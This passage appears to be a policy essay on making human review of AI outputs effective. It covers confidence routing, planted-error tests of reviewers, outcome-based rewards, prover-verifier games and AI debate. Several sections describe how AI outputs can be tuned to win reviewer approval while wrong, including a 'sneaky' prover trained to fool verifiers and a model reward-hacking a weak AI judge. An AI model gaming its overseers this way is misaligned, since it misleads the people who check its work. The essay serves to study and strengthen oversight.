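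Recording a radiologist's answers before and after seeing the AI draft may be more useful than the extra reading itself. A hospital can use the record to count how often its radiologists abandon a correct view, and can send disagreements to a colleague. Reading twice may also help a doctor in court, as the mock-juror study of double reading suggests, but it uses time the draft was meant to save.

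### Sending people the doubtful cases

A firm could instead concentrate its reviewers' time on the outputs most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) describes the usual method, in which each finished output gets a score and a person reviews it only if the score is below a threshold. Let *c* be the share of outputs that clear the threshold, *p* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of the remainder that end up right after review. The share that is right overall is

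*cp* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

This arrangement depends on the AI being right more often when its confidence scores are higher, as it was in Bansal's data. On each of the two sets of reviews, the AI made eight errors in 50 cases, and seven of the eight were among the 25 cases where it was less confident. A reviewer would catch more errors by checking only those 25 than by checking all 50 if the extra time per case raised the reviewer's catch rate by more than a seventh, for instance from 60% to 70%.

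*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that ask permission before acting. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so sending more actions for approval can leave less for any dangerous ones. In its models, the safest approach is to send fewer than all actions for approval. These results come from simulations on scored data, with no human reviewers.

Where a law requires a signature on every output, a firm can still tell the reviewer which parts of each document to check closely. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to choose those parts in *When Should Humans Step In?* They divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence, had a language model score them all, and calculated which were worth a person's time.

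Under their simplest assumptions, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

(how strongly the new information predicts the final judgement)² × (how much human scores vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict).

A person should judge rigour if the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for it while people's scores vary widely. A large gap between human and AI scores is not, on its own, a reason to ask for a human score. For example, if the AI always rates clarity one point too high, anyone can subtract the point.

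Human judgements on three of the ten aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted the final scores of up to 3,408 conference submissions almost as well as judgements on all ten. The best three were the same for every paper. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews instead of having people review papers this way, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. They also predicted what reviewers would conclude, and reviewers may be wrong about whether a paper's claims are true. In a hospital, the method would find the checks that best predict a doctor's verdict, even if doctors habitually overlook some errors.

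Showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty and leaving them to act on it has weaker support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested three measures, including warning people not to rely too much on the AI and highlighting the words it was unsure about. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

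### If the supplier adapts

None of these experiments trained a system to defeat the remedy being tested. We have to infer how well each remedy would withstand such a system by looking at who controls the information that reaches the reviewer.

Routing by the system's own confidence looks the most fragile. Suppose reviewers approve 98% of the correct drafts sent to them and 30% of the wrong ones, while drafts scored above a confidence threshold pass without review. Raising a draft's score above the threshold then increases its chance of getting through by two percentage points if it is correct and by 70 if it is wrong. A supplier that selects for approval therefore gains most from a system that reports high confidence when it is wrong.

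The buyer can make this harder by always reviewing the lowest-scoring fifth of outputs rather than those below a fixed threshold. The supplier then gains nothing by raising every score, but it still gains by raising the scores of wrong drafts. It is safer if the supplier doesn't control the score. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns from people's checks which tasks the AI handles badly and directs further checks to those tasks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. A confident-sounding draft can't change a fixed list of aspects to check, like the one Tan and colleagues found. But a supplier that knows the list can get those aspects right and neglect the others.

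The supplier also designs the heatmaps and written reasons. If it keeps the versions that get more outputs approved, Bansal's and Mishra's results suggest it will end up with explanations that make people agree more often, whether or not the output is right. A link to a laboratory result or a court opinion is less vulnerable to this, because the supplier doesn't control what the reviewer finds there. But the link helps only if the reviewer opens it, and the supplier still chooses which sources to link.

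If reviewers record an opinion before seeing the output, no supplier can edit that opinion. A supplier could still weaken this check by advertising an accuracy rate that makes reviewers doubt themselves, or by training its system on the reviewers' decisions. In the earlier example, comparing the AI's output with the doctor's opinion exposed 80 of the AI's 100 errors because the two made different mistakes. If the AI had been trained to make the same mistakes as the doctor, the comparison would expose none of them, however firmly the doctor stuck to the first opinion.

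Random checks by outsiders are harder to get around, because the choice of outputs to check doesn't depend on the system's confidence or the reviewer's habits. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price for experts to audit random samples of medical AI outputs. Suppose a supplier says that 1% of its confident outputs are wrong when the true figure is 5%. An audit of 200 of them would find about ten errors instead of the expected two, provided the auditors can determine the right answer without relying on the AI or the person who signed off.

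## Testing reviewers and rewarding outcomes instead of approval

An auditor who samples signed outputs has to work out which ones are wrong, which can take longer than the original review. Planting errors avoids this work, because whoever inserts a mistake knows where it is. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way.

### False threats in real bags

Threat image projection software at airports adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who miss too many false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners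 caught 88% of the false threats.

Airports do this partly because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a laboratory baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. A reviewer whose AI drafts are nearly always right is in a similar position, although reading a text differs from searching an image.

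*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how one research group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including a second searcher and enforced slower responses. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of cases in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists (who examine cells for signs of cancer), in which bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless items. The effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

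Chen and Howe tested a steadier version for breast screening. Volunteers searched noisy images for a letter or a fuzzy disc that stood in for a tumour. In the standard procedure, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image, and the researchers added images with targets to raise the share containing one from 4% to 44%. The planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, so the volunteers became more willing to report a target without clearly getting better at recognising one. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. But they compared planting with the two-person procedure, so the result doesn't show that planting is useless where only one person reviews each case. Each experiment also had only 14 initial searchers, none of them a radiologist.

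Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten errors, and a reviewer catches five of them while sending back 20 correct drafts. If planted errors make the reviewer suspicious enough to catch seven but send back 50 correct drafts, there are 15 more needless rejections for each extra error caught. A hospital might accept that tradeoff when checking drug doses but not when checking spelling.

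### What a catch rate measures

Suppose a hospital plants 200 errors in AI drafts and its doctors catch 150. The catch rate is 75%, and the usual 95% interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06,

or about 69% to 81%. The interval would be wider if a few doctors accounted for most of the misses.

This interval accounts only for chance variation in which planted errors the doctors caught, not for whether real errors are as easy to catch. Suppose half the planted errors were obvious, and the doctors caught 95% of those and 55% of the subtle ones. If 90% of the system's real errors are subtle, the doctors would catch only about 59% of all real errors at the same rates, well below the interval.

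Even airports struggle to make their tests realistic. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Testing reviewers with the obvious mistakes that Draft One can insert into police reports has the same weakness.

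Errors that reviewers signed off on and an audit later found would make better test material. The hospital would have to keep updating this material, because a system selected because reviewers approve its outputs may make errors that look different from last year's.

A test should also record what reviewers do about an error, since noticing it may not be enough. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a correct rating as with a wrong one. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one. Many apparently noticed that something was wrong but didn't change their own rating.

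### Making the test a legal duty

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, proposed that the Act require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare the outcomes of human-reviewed decisions with those the AI would have produced alone. In The Parliament Magazine, Johannes Walter called for randomised controlled trials as part of the assessment a system must pass before sale. He argued that the law should not rely on people to prevent harm if they turned out to be unable to do so. The final Act does not explicitly require such tests.

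Walter also wants reviewers to learn how their past decisions turned out. In an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but did not improve decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same, which is rarely true of a frequently updated AI product.

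The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from similar evidence that overseers are unreliable, but emphasises institutions more than tests. He proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing rules on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail and adding checks on them, as democracies do with officials. Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, government agencies would likewise have to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

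Testing reviewers requires a large number of drafts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65% between two versions of a product, a hospital would need about 330 planted errors for each version. If it planted errors in 2% of drafts, that would take 16,500 drafts per version. Large hospital groups could manage this, but a small law firm could not, so suppliers or professional bodies would probably have to pool results from many users.

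Planting errors in live work can also cause harm. A planted dosing error could reach a patient if the software failed to remove it after the doctor signed, whereas a missed false gun endangers nobody because it was never in the bag. Testing on old cases avoids this danger, but doctors who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than usual. A compromise is to mix old cases into the ordinary queue and tell reviewers in general terms that some drafts are tests, as airports and Chen and Howe did. This would work only if reviewers couldn't recognise the old cases.

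Despite these drawbacks, planting errors could keep reviewers checking if they gain something from each error they catch. If a system makes errors in 0.5% of drafts, planting errors in another 2% makes a reviewer five times as likely to find one in any given draft.

### Paying for what happens later

Testing reviewers doesn't change the supplier's incentive if the supplier still earns more when reviewers approve more outputs. The supplier could instead train its system on what happened after approval, or the buyer could choose a system on that basis. A radiology model would learn from biopsy results instead of radiologists' signatures, and a credit model from repayments instead of loan officers' decisions.

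The two invented drafting systems from the start show how much this could change. The reviewer signed 922 of System A's 1,000 drafts, 40 of them wrong, and about 958 of System B's, 96 of them wrong. Acceptance favours B. Suppose the buyer instead gives a point for each signed draft and takes away two if the draft later proves wrong. If a share *s* of the wrong drafts come to light, the scores are

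A: 922 − 80*s*  B: 958 − 192*s*.

When every error comes to light, A scores 842 and B scores 766. When only 5% do, which is the share of insurance denials that patients appeal, B scores higher, by about 948 to 918. A scores higher only if at least about a third of errors surface. Harsher penalties would lower that threshold, but where errors rarely surface, scoring on outcomes differs little from scoring on approval.

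Outcomes also arrive late. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and a missed cancer may cause no symptoms until long after the scan. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Cursor, by contrast, could collect users' reactions to its code suggestions and update its model within hours.

Other outcomes are never observed. A bank can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose its officers reject most self-employed applicants and accept only those with large savings, which the bank's data don't record. The accepted ones repay well, so a model trained on repayments may learn that self-employment is safe and recommend lending to self-employed people without savings. Similarly, doctors order biopsies of what looks suspicious, so a model trained on biopsies learns little about the tumours that nobody noticed.

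The bank could find out whether the people it would normally reject would repay by lending to a random few of them. If it lent to 20 of them and 15% defaulted, it would have about three bad loans. A hospital can't take biopsies from a random sample of healthy-looking women, but it can follow them until their next screening, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

### How banks track overrides

EU banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need already have to examine what happens after people overrule those models. Article 172(3) of the EU's capital requirements regulation, quoted in full in a bank's question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), requires them to record each override of a borrower's risk grade and who was responsible. They must then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including separately for each person.

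The bank that asked the question describes one way to do this. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, and analysts override it because they expect only 2%. If 3% default, the analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, but they overcorrected, and the bank should adjust its estimates. A similar record for AI drafts would show which reviewers' corrections improve the drafts and which make them worse.

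A record of overrides can't reveal false approvals, because the reviewer changed nothing in those cases. Banks partly make up for this by comparing predicted and actual defaults across all their loans. A hospital or law firm would likewise have to check a sample of the drafts its reviewers approved unchanged.

The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, covers models that learn to predict people's judgements in its guide to internal models. It expects banks to check regularly that different people don't label similar cases in systematically different ways. A supplier that trains on approvals could run the same check, though it would not reveal an error that every reviewer misses.

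American banks have less binding guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, describes "outcomes analysis" as comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the comparison also helps to assess that judgement. But supervisors will not criticise banks merely for not following the guidance, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

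### Training outputs to be checkable

Rewarding only correct outcomes can make a system more accurate but its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training for correctness alone produced the least readable reasoning, as scored by an AI.

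Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this by training two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in one of two assigned roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong ones that did. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, and repeated the cycle. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

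The method also helped people, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. Reviewers given 45 seconds became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they did as well as they had with the original model, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. It solved about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax".

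People also seemed to get worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Such a prover could help anyone who needs realistic planted errors.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. Their version of the original method got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

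That test matters because work can feel easier to check without people checking it any better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display that sets out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

### Paying a second system to object

Debate gives the reviewer an opponent's objections as well as the original argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two AI debaters read a story that the judge could not see and argued for different answers to a question about it. They wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. The judge then chose an answer.

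Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers did. An ordinary drafting tool resembles the single adviser, so selecting it for approval could do harm that the same selection would not do in a debate.

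More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, without hiding a source text from them. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side in debates about detective stories more jargon, longer arguments, logical fallacies or a carefully placed early claim. This moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

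*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments in which weaker AIs judged stronger ones' answers to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points without much increase in rejections of right ones. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so a full debate may be unnecessary. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the answer less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A hospital could similarly have a second company's system criticise each draft, if that company were paid only for faults that proved real.

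Debate can also make training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the model learned to exploit its mistakes, so reward rose while accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions, and rewarded each critique for the votes it took from the solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Without a word limit, though, the critic learned to win nearly every case by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments.

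### Telling checkable from persuasive

Kenton and colleagues could see that their first model was exploiting the judge only because they knew the answers to the problems. Going by the judge's approval alone, the model seemed to be making progress throughout. Kirchner's method requires correct answers even during training, because without them nobody could tell the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky prover's. As a test, Kirchner's team also rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. After several rounds of training, it could still succeed against smaller verifiers. The researchers counted it as successful only when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

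Approvals will rise whether a supplier makes its drafts clearer or more persuasive. Clearer drafts should help reviewers reject more of the wrong ones, while more persuasive drafts should lead reviewers to accept more of them. Approval data can't distinguish these effects unless someone knows which drafts were wrong. Planting errors in a small set of drafts ensures that someone knows this for those cases, so it can test a new way of presenting drafts as well as the reviewers.

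People's own judgement offers limited protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false answers. False claims were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth, but people who were unsure found truth and falsehood equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and the researchers suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. Reviewers are probably least sure in the cases where they are most likely to approve a false output.

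### What a regulator could require

A regulator could require organisations to plant errors in AI outputs and report how often reviewers approve them. Reporting a separate rate for each type of error would show whether reviewers who catch most invented citations often miss omissions. The report should also include how many correct outputs reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything never approves an error.

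Independent auditors could then check a random sample of signed outputs against the underlying evidence. This would estimate how many signed outputs are wrong, and comparing that estimate with the results of a planted-error test can reveal a bad test. Suppose a supplier reports that 3% of its drafts are wrong before review, and reviewers catch 75% of planted errors. Of 1,000 drafts, 30 would be wrong, and reviewers should sign only seven or eight of them. If the audit suggests that they signed about 20, either the supplier's drafts are much worse than it reports, or reviewers catch only a third of real errors and the planted ones were too easy. Reviewers' employers would need to keep the original drafts, as California's police departments must, so that auditors could find out which explanation is right.

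Regulators could also require suppliers to disclose whether approvals, edits or acceptance rates influence how they train a model or choose which version to release. The AI Act's documentation rules already require suppliers to state what a high-risk system is designed to optimise for, but a supplier might answer "accuracy" while using acceptance to measure it. With the more specific disclosure, auditors would know to repeat their tests when approvals have influenced a new version. They could then run a blind test of whether reviewers sign off on a larger share of its wrong outputs than of the old version's.
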